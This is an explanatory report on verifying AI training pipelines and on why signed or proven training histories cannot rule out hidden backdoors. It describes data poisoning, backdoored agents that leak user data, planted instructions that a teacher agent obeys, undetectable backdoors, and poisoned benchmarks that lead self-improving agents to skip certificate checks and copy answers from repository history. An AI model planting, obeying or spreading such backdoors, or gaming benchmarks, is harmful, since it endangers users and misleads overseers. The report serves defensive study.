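The riskiest open problem is proving the gradient calculation of a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has yet done. The goal is a model with just one million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes network taps and random sampling. Its preferred check is to rerun the sampled work on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

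The blueprint covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet extend to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or to runs spread over several data centres. It also leaves out the later training on people's preferences, where L uses V's judgements. A working version would therefore cover L's model only up to the point where V's data enters, and wouldn't cover F's adapter, which F trains later still.

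### What the verifier still relies on

Even if F proved every step, H would still rely on the cryptography. Liao and colleagues' commitments are secure only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could do. Some newer systems avoid this assumption by using only hash functions. The cryptographic assumptions are the least worrying ones H makes, because many people have tried to break them for decades.

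The software is a more immediate concern. While speeding up one inference prover, Xia and colleagues found that their reworked code did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so they could change the weights and the proof would still verify. H could have concluded only that some model produced the answer, not that F's model did. The checking program is a single point of failure, but H can have it reviewed, and the same program can serve many suppliers.

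H also has to check what the proof establishes. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is valid, but the customer doesn't get the large model they paid for. Training has a similar problem because the recipe leaves some choices to the trainer. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who picks the random seed can bias the model and still prove that every step was correct. They instead prove that the model is close to the mathematically best one for the data. This works only for simple models whose training problem is convex, meaning that any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. It doesn't work for a neural network like F's.

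Finally, a commitment fixes the data but doesn't show where it came from. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a health-care institution authenticates its datasets, and the provider proves that its model's answers are linked to one of them. H could ask F to prove that another hospital had approved D, without seeing any patient's record. H would then rely on that hospital to have approved good data.

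### When the answer comes from outside the computation

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that it is impossible in general to prove a dataset is genuine without relying on someone's signature, though such a proof would be better. They study computations that consult an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test, which they call an oracle.

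Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes a set of tests only a laboratory can run, and wants to convince a partner without revealing the molecule. Assume that, without the laboratory, the test results are as unpredictable as coin tosses. A cheat with no such molecule can pick a molecule at random, invent results in which it passes every test, and run the honest company's proving program on them. The partner then receives exactly the messages an honest company would send if those results were real.

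The partner can detect the fraud only by asking the laboratory about that particular molecule, so it must know which molecule to ask about. Any protocol that detects the fraud therefore also reveals an honest company's secret. The result holds even if both sides may spend much more time than the original computation took. It also holds for debate, in which two competing provers try to convince the verifier. It doesn't rule out proofs for particular sources whose structure a protocol could exploit.

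The source can solve this problem by signing each answer together with the question. The company then proves that it holds signed results showing that its molecule passes. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the partner never has to contact the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every such computation and that the proofs are quick to verify, assuming only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The source must sign only genuine answers and keep its key private.

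In the example pipeline, the outside source is V's experts. L might want to prove that it trained on their real judgements without revealing the questions, which are a trade secret. If V signs each pair of answers together with the experts' choice, L can prove that every judgement it used carries V's signature and that it carried out the training steps correctly. But H would have to assume that V signs only what the experts actually chose. No further proof can remove that assumption, because the signed records are the only information about the experts' judgements in L's computation.

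If V signed each completed batch, the signature would expose later changes, as a recorded digest would, but not changes made before V signed. The experts could instead sign their own judgements on their own devices, as Chiesa and colleagues suggest for physicians. Someone who broke into V's systems could then delete judgements but not reverse them. H would rely on the experts and their devices, and on V to say which keys belong to real doctors.

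## Why a verified history does not show safe behaviour

Suppose V's experts sign their own judgements, L and F prove every training step, and C attests to the software and weights it serves. H would then have a complete and accurate history of its assistant but still wouldn't know whether the assistant has a hidden trigger.

### Two missing premises

Claims about process fit together because each record names its inputs and outputs by digest. Simplified, the records from L and F are

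base = train(web text, V's judgements)
adapter = tune(base, D).

If both records give the same digest for the base, H can substitute one into the other:

adapter = tune(train(web text, V's judgements), D).

However long the chain gets, H only needs to assume, as usual, that nobody can find two files with the same digest. Identity claims combine in the same way. If C serves the file with digest *d*₁, and F released the file with digest *d*₁, then C serves the file F released.

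No such substitution works for "has no backdoor". For a single training step, the argument would have to run like this:

1. The inputs are harmless.
2. The step ran as recorded.
3. Any step of this kind that runs as recorded on harmless inputs gives a harmless output.
4. Therefore the output is harmless.

Signatures, attestation, replay and zero-knowledge proofs can all support line 2, and they differ mainly in whom H has to trust. None of them supports line 1 or line 3. A programmer who compiles a program can check line 1 by reading the source code, and line 3 holds if the compiler is sound. In training, however, nobody can read all of a lab's training text, and a correct training program can still produce a model with a backdoor, because it is designed to fit the data.

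Attested or proven test results show how the model behaved, but only on particular questions, and an attacker would choose a trigger that those questions don't contain. If the trigger is a random five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a test of a billion different phrases has about a 3 in 10¹⁵ chance of including it.

### How little poisoned data it takes

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes the model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. H can hope to catch sabotage with benchmarks, and standard evaluations would probably reveal a systematic political bias too. Backdoors are harder to catch, and so are secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models were not yet capable of secret loyalty.

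They consider poisoned training data the main route of attack, and they list nation-states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. One person can carry out such an attack. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and the text let users get past the model's safety guardrails. This required no forgery, so DeepSeek could have published an accurate digest of every file it used and line 1 would still have been false.

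Backdoors of this kind go back at least to BadNets (2017), which taught image classifiers to respond to a visible patch (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*). Later work on language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would have to supply an enormous amount of text to backdoor a large model, so larger models seemed safer.

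Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

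In fine-tuning too, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

An auditor would struggle to find so few documents by sampling. The 13-billion-parameter model's training text would fill about 155 million documents of the same length as the planted ones. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a planted one.

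Banerjee and Aarne say the result suggests that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The flat trend makes that plausible, but Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. When they continued training a model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

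An attacker could evade Liu and Sharma's replay system by packing planted documents into a few training steps. But Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples filled more of each batch, models needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of successive updates. The attacker would then face a trade-off between escaping the replays and planting a backdoor that works. Souly and colleagues filled at most half of a batch with poisoned examples, so they didn't test the extreme case of a single poisoned step.

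### Backdoors from upstream

F can keep its own dataset clean and still ship a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three points where an attacker could enter the supply chain of AI agents that use tools or browse the web. In each case, the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information to the attacker when a trigger appeared.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | How often the trigger worked |
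|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 examples, added to about 4,000 clean ones | 97% of tool-use tasks |
| Base model | the weights a developer starts from | above 90% of tool-use tasks and 100% of web tasks, after further training on thousands of clean examples |
| Environment | a tool or web page that an agent visits while it collects training examples | 100% of tool-use tasks and 92% of web tasks |

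The second row is F's situation if L's base has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues began with models trained on 25% or 50% poisoned data, far more than an attacker needs, so the result shows only that a strongly implanted backdoor survives. A separate test started from 5%. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which a backdoored agent can do.

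The poisoned environment is the hardest case for provenance. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent carrying out tasks and then train a smaller model on the recordings. Here the attacker planted instructions in what the teacher read, and the teacher obeyed them. The attacker never touched the dataset, which accurately recorded what the teacher did, so a data team could sign it in good faith.

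Models that had not been trained on these recordings already followed the same planted instructions in 17% of tool-use tasks and 41% of web tasks, so training on the recordings made an existing weakness much worse. Boisvert and colleagues also screened the data with four models built to flag harmful content. The best result was on the web data, where one model caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. That would have left more than 370 poisoned examples, and 225 were enough for a backdoor to begin to take hold.

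The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study by Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can persist through safety training, and Souly and colleagues note that it found larger models more likely to keep them. However, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a specialised form of adversarial training that doesn't require knowing the trigger removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested.

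### Data that looks harmless

Line 1 also assumes that a careful enough reader could recognise harmful data. Subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, makes this doubtful. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls too.

The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, when a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote numbers for a Qwen student. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, if the two models start from the same weights, under suitable conditions training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

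*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a teacher model passing on a backdoor rather than a harmless preference for owls. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on number sequences containing no names or French, then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the same model without this training. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than plain text, so a dataset of ordinary files would probably transfer less.

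Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter and usually disappeared if the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) changed between training and use. It vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so both results may be right for the models tested.

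Tang and colleagues also found that transfer can occur without a shared starting point, though it is far weaker. In their small Pythia models, when teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for three animal preferences.

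Ordinary text may carry traits between more kinds of model than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the effect to ordinary datasets and report that it worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which one trained on it. The attack could plant behaviours that a password switches on. It survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

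These results make it hard to say what "harmless" means in line 1. The same list of numbers can pass a habit to one model but not to another, so harmlessness isn't a property of the dataset alone. H could define harmless data as data that gives a harmless model. Line 3 would then be nearly true by definition, but to check line 1, H would already have to know whether the model was harmless. In practice, the lineage graph should record which model wrote a dataset, as well as which people collected it.

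### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest trainer can also break line 3 deliberately, without touching the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a backdoored classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key, *bk*. For any application *x*, it can compute

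*x*′ = Activate(*x*, *bk*),

where *x*′ is almost identical to *x* but gets the opposite decision. The company could sell this as a service, telling applicants which insignificant digits to change. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from a classifier that the company trained honestly.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in how much the person looking for the backdoor can see.

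| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | answers to any questions it asks | the full model and the training data |
| Which models | any classifier | certain simple networks with one hidden layer |
| What the trainer does | adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input | follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random starting values from a doctored source |
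| Assumption | digital signatures are secure | certain mathematical problems, such as ones about lattices, are hard |

In the black-box case, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The white-box result is more troubling for checks on training, because the trainer follows the training procedure and tampers only with its random values. A zero-knowledge proof covering every step would therefore verify, and the tampered values look random even if the trainer discloses them.

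Liu and Sharma rely on inspecting the initial weights, which would not find the backdoor in the networks this theorem covers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, that the trainer prove it sampled the randomness correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it jointly. They add that these measures help only when the customer specifies the training and buys nothing but computing power. F also supplies expertise, including the choice of D and R, which makes the problem much harder.

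The theorem is about what a trainer could do, so it gives no reason to think that any particular model has a backdoor. How well it applies to today's language models depends on what the inspector can see. H sees only C's answers, and the black-box result is a strong reason to doubt that questions alone could ever rule out a backdoor. An inspector with the weights is in a better position. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that researchers have built backdoors into language models that nobody can feasibly trigger without the key, even with the weights. It adds that these backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might still notice one.

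Another construction hides backdoors in language models with heavy cryptographic machinery. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call it far from practical and note that even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits. Their own backdoors are undetectable, except with small probability, even to someone with unlimited computing time. But these backdoors need a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, which today's language models don't have.

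Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions. By their measure, someone without the key can find manipulated inputs at least as powerful as the key holder's, so the key gives its owner no advantage, although the backdoor remains undetectable.

Choudhary and colleagues studied the models closest to those people use. They edited the weights of trained image classifiers and proved, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from the same classifier with random noise added. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. If the classifier's maker had signed the original release, though, anyone who checked the signature would reject the edited copy, because its digest differs from the original's.

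An outsider who can only poison data has less power than a trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that poisoning teaches a model the trigger rule by example. A defender with the model and as many labelled examples could therefore recover the rule by running the attacker's training procedure. If a rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't plant it. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

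The argument assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but H wouldn't have any until something had gone wrong. The proof also covers only poisoning that introduces the secret rule through the labels, and excludes training examples that the attacker has optimised around a secret.

### What detectors can find

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful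 approach, especially as models grew.

The four best detectors in a 2024 round on language models scored 1.0, meaning that they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. That round only included backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst score fell to about 0.5, which is what guessing would score. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and weaker triggers had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

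Some of the weaknesses the detectors found were accidental. For example, an image classifier can learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They caused false alarms, and they are a counterexample to line 3 because they can arise when nobody has done anything wrong.

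Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest current systems.

Microsoft has since published a scanner that tries to extract the poisoned examples a model memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, in tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. These are good results, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five on average would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft's scanner may also miss triggers that vary with context.

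Other tools give an auditor only a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public model that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would still have to guess the marker's exact form.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and read part of a trigger phrase directly from a model's weights, without running the model or knowing that it had a backdoor. But when Khilar simulated an attacker who knew which part of the network the method examined, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases, and the backdoor was no less reliable. Attackers can test their models against any published detector before releasing them.

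Tests may also make detectors look better than they are. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, earlier test sets contained no clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. F might deliberately train the assistant to give an emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain. In the weights, this could look much like a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues ran into false alarms with a detector that watches for unusual activity linked to fine-tuning. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of innocent tool-use tasks and all innocent web tasks, because the data used to define normal activity didn't match the agent's real work.

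### What a verified history is still good for

Even if H buys scanners, it has reason to keep the records, because they make scanners more useful. Several detectors subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and examine the difference, so the auditor needs the genuine base, which L's signature identifies. F could also declare the chest-pain rule in a signed record, so that an auditor who found it would know it was intended. Subtraction misses any backdoor that F inherited from L, because the backdoor is in both models and cancels out. Someone must therefore scan L's base separately.

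Verified training also rules out some kinds of attack. If L and F can show that they followed the recipe from publicly chosen random values, nobody doctored the starting values or edited the weights after training. An attacker must then work mainly through the data, and Kaneko's result limits how well many triggers can be hidden there. In the example pipeline, that leaves the web text, V's judgements, D and whatever produced D to search.

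Records matter most after someone finds a backdoor. If a user stumbles on the trigger phrase and L has a commitment to the training data, L can search the data for the phrase, find the planted documents, and identify who supplied them and what else came from the same source. The lineage graph then shows which other models need checking. Without these records, the discovery would help with only one model.

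Records can also deter attackers, but only those who risk their reputation or business if they are identified. V's experts would hesitate to sign a false judgement, and F has contracts and a reputation to protect. Records don't deter someone who plants 250 documents on the open web without signing anything, or an intruder who uses stolen credentials to sign in someone else's name.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend four defences, and provenance is part of only one of them, auditing training data. Two others are securing the systems that build models and examining the finished models. The fourth, AI control, assumes that nobody may ever be certain a model is clean, so it monitors the model and blocks harmful actions while it runs. H can do some of this itself. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* leaked data through tools that could reach the outside world, so an assistant without such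 tools couldn't leak patient records that way, though it could still give a patient the wrong dose.

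## When AI models help to build the pipeline

The monitors that would stop H's assistant from doing harm are software, and AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs. Models also write and grade training data and run evaluations. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a substantial part of its own later versions, which people then review. A model can therefore help build its successor.

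### A loop in the lineage graph

Suppose L is training a model, L₂, to replace its current base model, L₁. L₁ writes part of the training script and some of the practice questions. It also grades V's judgements and discards those it rates as careless. When L₂ is finished, L₁ writes the tests and marks the answers.

| Artifact | Made directly from |
|---|---|
| training script | code from L's engineers and from L₁ |
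| training data | web text, L₁'s questions, the judgements that L₁ kept |
| L₂ | training script, training data |
| test report | L₂'s answers, L₁'s tests and marks |

This graph has no loop as long as each version has its own entry, because L₁ existed before L₂. But if L draws it by role, with one entry for "our model" and another for "our training script", it has a loop, since the model helps to make the script and the script makes the model. Fixing only one may not help, because the other can reintroduce the fault, which is how Thompson's compromised compiler survived.

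The loop matters much more for some claims than for others. It hardly affects the identity claim "C serves the weights L released", because digests and signatures work as before. L₁ joins the trusted base for that claim only if L₁ wrote the software that checks the digests and signatures. A replay or a zero-knowledge proof can still confirm the process claim "L trained L₂ on this data with this script", whoever wrote the script, provided that L₁ didn't write the checking program.

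L₁'s involvement most weakens the claim that L₂ has no hidden trigger. L₁ could have planted the trigger in the script or the data, and it also chose the tests that might have revealed it. L₁ appears in every support for the claim, like the scanner that H's two evaluators shared.

The supports also grow with each generation. If L₂ helps to build L₃ in the same way, and so on, the support for the claim about the tenth model includes the nine before it. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that all its successors keep. The chance that the tenth model is free of such faults is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real faults may fade, since training doesn't copy a model exactly. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted weakened under further training on clean text. But L can't count on this for a fault it doesn't know about.

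### Poisoned benchmarks

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could put a fault into such a loop. They used coding agents that rewrite the software around their language model, such as prompts and tools, while the model itself stays fixed. Each agent attempts a benchmark (a set of tasks with automatic scoring), studies its attempts, changes its software and tries again. High-scoring versions become the parents of later ones. The attacker controls only the benchmark.

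In runs of three published agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself, while SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) and Hyperagents mostly rewrite the instructions in their own prompts.

Each of the main benchmark's five tasks was to write a function that fetches a web page over an encrypted connection. Such a function normally checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real server. In the poisoned version, every test server presented a certificate that no authority had signed, so the only way to pass was to skip the check. Programmers sometimes skip the check for private test servers, so the benchmark doesn't look malicious.

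Roesner and Kohno then ran the evolved agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks in which the servers had valid certificates. Code that skips the certificate check in these tasks lets an attacker impersonate the server.

| Agent | Model | Poisoned runs in which all 30 solutions skipped the check |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 2 |
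| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 2 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 2 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 1 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 2 |

None of the 30 solutions skipped the check in the other four poisoned runs or in any of the eight runs on a clean version of the benchmark. The contaminated agents also skipped it in most of their solutions to larger tasks where fetching a page was incidental, such as looking up a user's profile picture.

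The attack sometimes failed. The original Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions discourage changes that help with only one kind of task, and in early trials it never built the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite those instructions, which a real attacker couldn't do. With gpt-oss-120b, the altered agent built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, the attack failed in this agent but succeeded in the other two, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

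A stronger model isn't necessarily safer. In early trials of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 found the benchmark's answers in the code repository's history and copied them, which made it more likely to introduce the unsafe code those answers contained.

A second benchmark was meant to teach the agents to write an actual backdoor, but this mostly failed. The task was to write a function that returns one record from a database. The poisoned solution returned the whole database if the request contained a certain keyword.

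- When the tests didn't require the keyword, none of four runs on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that wrote the backdoor into new code.
- When the tests did require it, Qwen3.5-397B on the same agent put the backdoor into 12 of 30 held-out solutions in one run and none in the other. Most of the remaining solutions in the first run were too malformed to work at all. With gpt-oss-120b, the single run had no effect.
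- SICA with Qwen3.5-397B and Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 showed no effect within four generations. Both worked out that the missing keyword was why they failed the tests, but neither turned it into a general rule.

Roesner and Kohno suspect that the attack works best with unsafe coding habits that are already common, such as skipping a certificate check. A custom backdoor isn't one of these. They later had partial success with two other common habits, including failing to verify signatures on login tokens.

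### Cleaning and reviewing a contaminated agent

Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent of each kind continue to evolve on other benchmarks, but this didn't remove the contamination. The table gives the number of unsafe solutions out of 30 afterwards.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clean version of the benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
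| a general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| a benchmark designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last benchmark helped, and its designer had to know what the flaw was. Even then, only Hyperagents lost the unsafe instruction completely. SICA kept a milder, conditional version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one.

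As a safeguard, SICA already had three reviewers, copies of the agent's own model with different prompts, assess every change before it took effect. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes changes flagged the instruction as a "security anti-pattern", but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

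Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer prompted to veto security problems. It approved the first change on the grounds that the change applied only to testing, and half of the resulting agent's solutions were unsafe. It objected to the next change, and the solutions after that were all safe.

These experiments changed only the software around a model, so they don't show that L₁ would pass a flaw on to L₂ through training. Roesner and Kohno also know of no production code written by the agents they tested. But the attack needed no forgery, so a signed record of every step, including the benchmark's digest and each reviewer's approval, would have been accurate.

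### Löb's theorem

In these experiments, an agent accepted its next version because of a score. A more cautious agent might demand a mathematical proof that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies such agents. The paper calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to the obvious way of designing them.

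Let T be the formal theory the agent reasons in, meaning its axioms and rules of proof, and assume that T includes basic arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this for every φ. By Löb's theorem, though, T can prove it only when T can prove φ itself. A consistent T therefore can't prove it for every φ, because T would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

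The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (b) T proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ.
- (c) T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

T can also express sentences that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence ψ that is equivalent to (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ states "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ, and reason inside T:

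1. ψ implies (□ψ → φ), so by (a) and (b), □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ).
2. By (b) again, □ψ implies (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By (c), □ψ implies □□ψ. With step 2, this gives □ψ → □φ.
4. The assumption is □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. Step 4 is exactly what ψ states, so T has proved ψ.
6. By (a), T proves □ψ, and with step 4 it proves φ.

Suppose an agent L₁ reasons in T and acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build L₂, which would follow the same rule. L₁ can't check L₂'s future actions one by one, because a more capable successor will think of actions that L₁ hasn't. It needs a general argument that L₂ will take an action only if T proves the action is safe, and that the action will therefore be safe. The second step requires □φ → φ for every possible action, which T can't prove. L₁ therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

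L₁ could approve an L₂ that reasons in a weaker theory, if T proves that the weaker theory is sound. L₂ would then have to choose a still weaker theory for L₃, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose L₁'s theory starts from ordinary arithmetic and adds, ten times over, the axiom that everything provable so far is true. Each successor has to give up one of these axioms, so after ten generations none are left.

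### Ways around the obstacle, and their costs

The obstacle blocks the straightforward design, but not every design. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a strength fixed at the start. The paper also stresses that delegating is harder than acting, because the first agent has to vouch for any judgement the second might make. It suggests that a self-modifying machine might have to accept limits on which parts of its own code it can rewrite.

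Another response is to change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to give up a common assumption, such as one of conditions (a) to (c) or the principle that whatever is known is true.

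Probabilistic reasoning offers a third way out, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), with agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results. They define an agent as *trusting* its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent needs to know the rule by which it will decide later, but not what it will do.

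The assumptions are strong. A modification can change only one future response and can't cause further modifications. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their proofs sketches and describe a more realistic theory as a conjecture.

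Their kind of trust also doesn't distinguish good aims from bad ones. An agent with a corrupted goal that met the same conditions would not want to correct the corruption. L needs to know whether people should trust L₁, a question that Demski and colleagues consider perhaps even more important than whether L₁ trusts L₂.

### What an automated gate can guarantee

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that reason about their successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers any automatic gate, such as a test suite or a reviewing model, that accepts or rejects each proposed update. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The proof builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way.

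Making the gate random doesn't restore the guarantee. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy might not help much in L's pipeline, because L₁ may both write the updates and act as the gate.

A gate that accepts only updates proven to be better never accepts a bad one, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. Proving that an update is better also requires proving that the old version fails, and sometimes the old version fails only by running forever. No fixed proof system can prove this in every case.

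If L limits the running time of each test and the number of proposals, the problem becomes solvable, because the gate can test every proposal. But the gate then guarantees improvement only on the time-limited test. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes one task fast and breaks another, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true score drops to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The gate accepted every update because each one raised the measured score. Occasionally retesting with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

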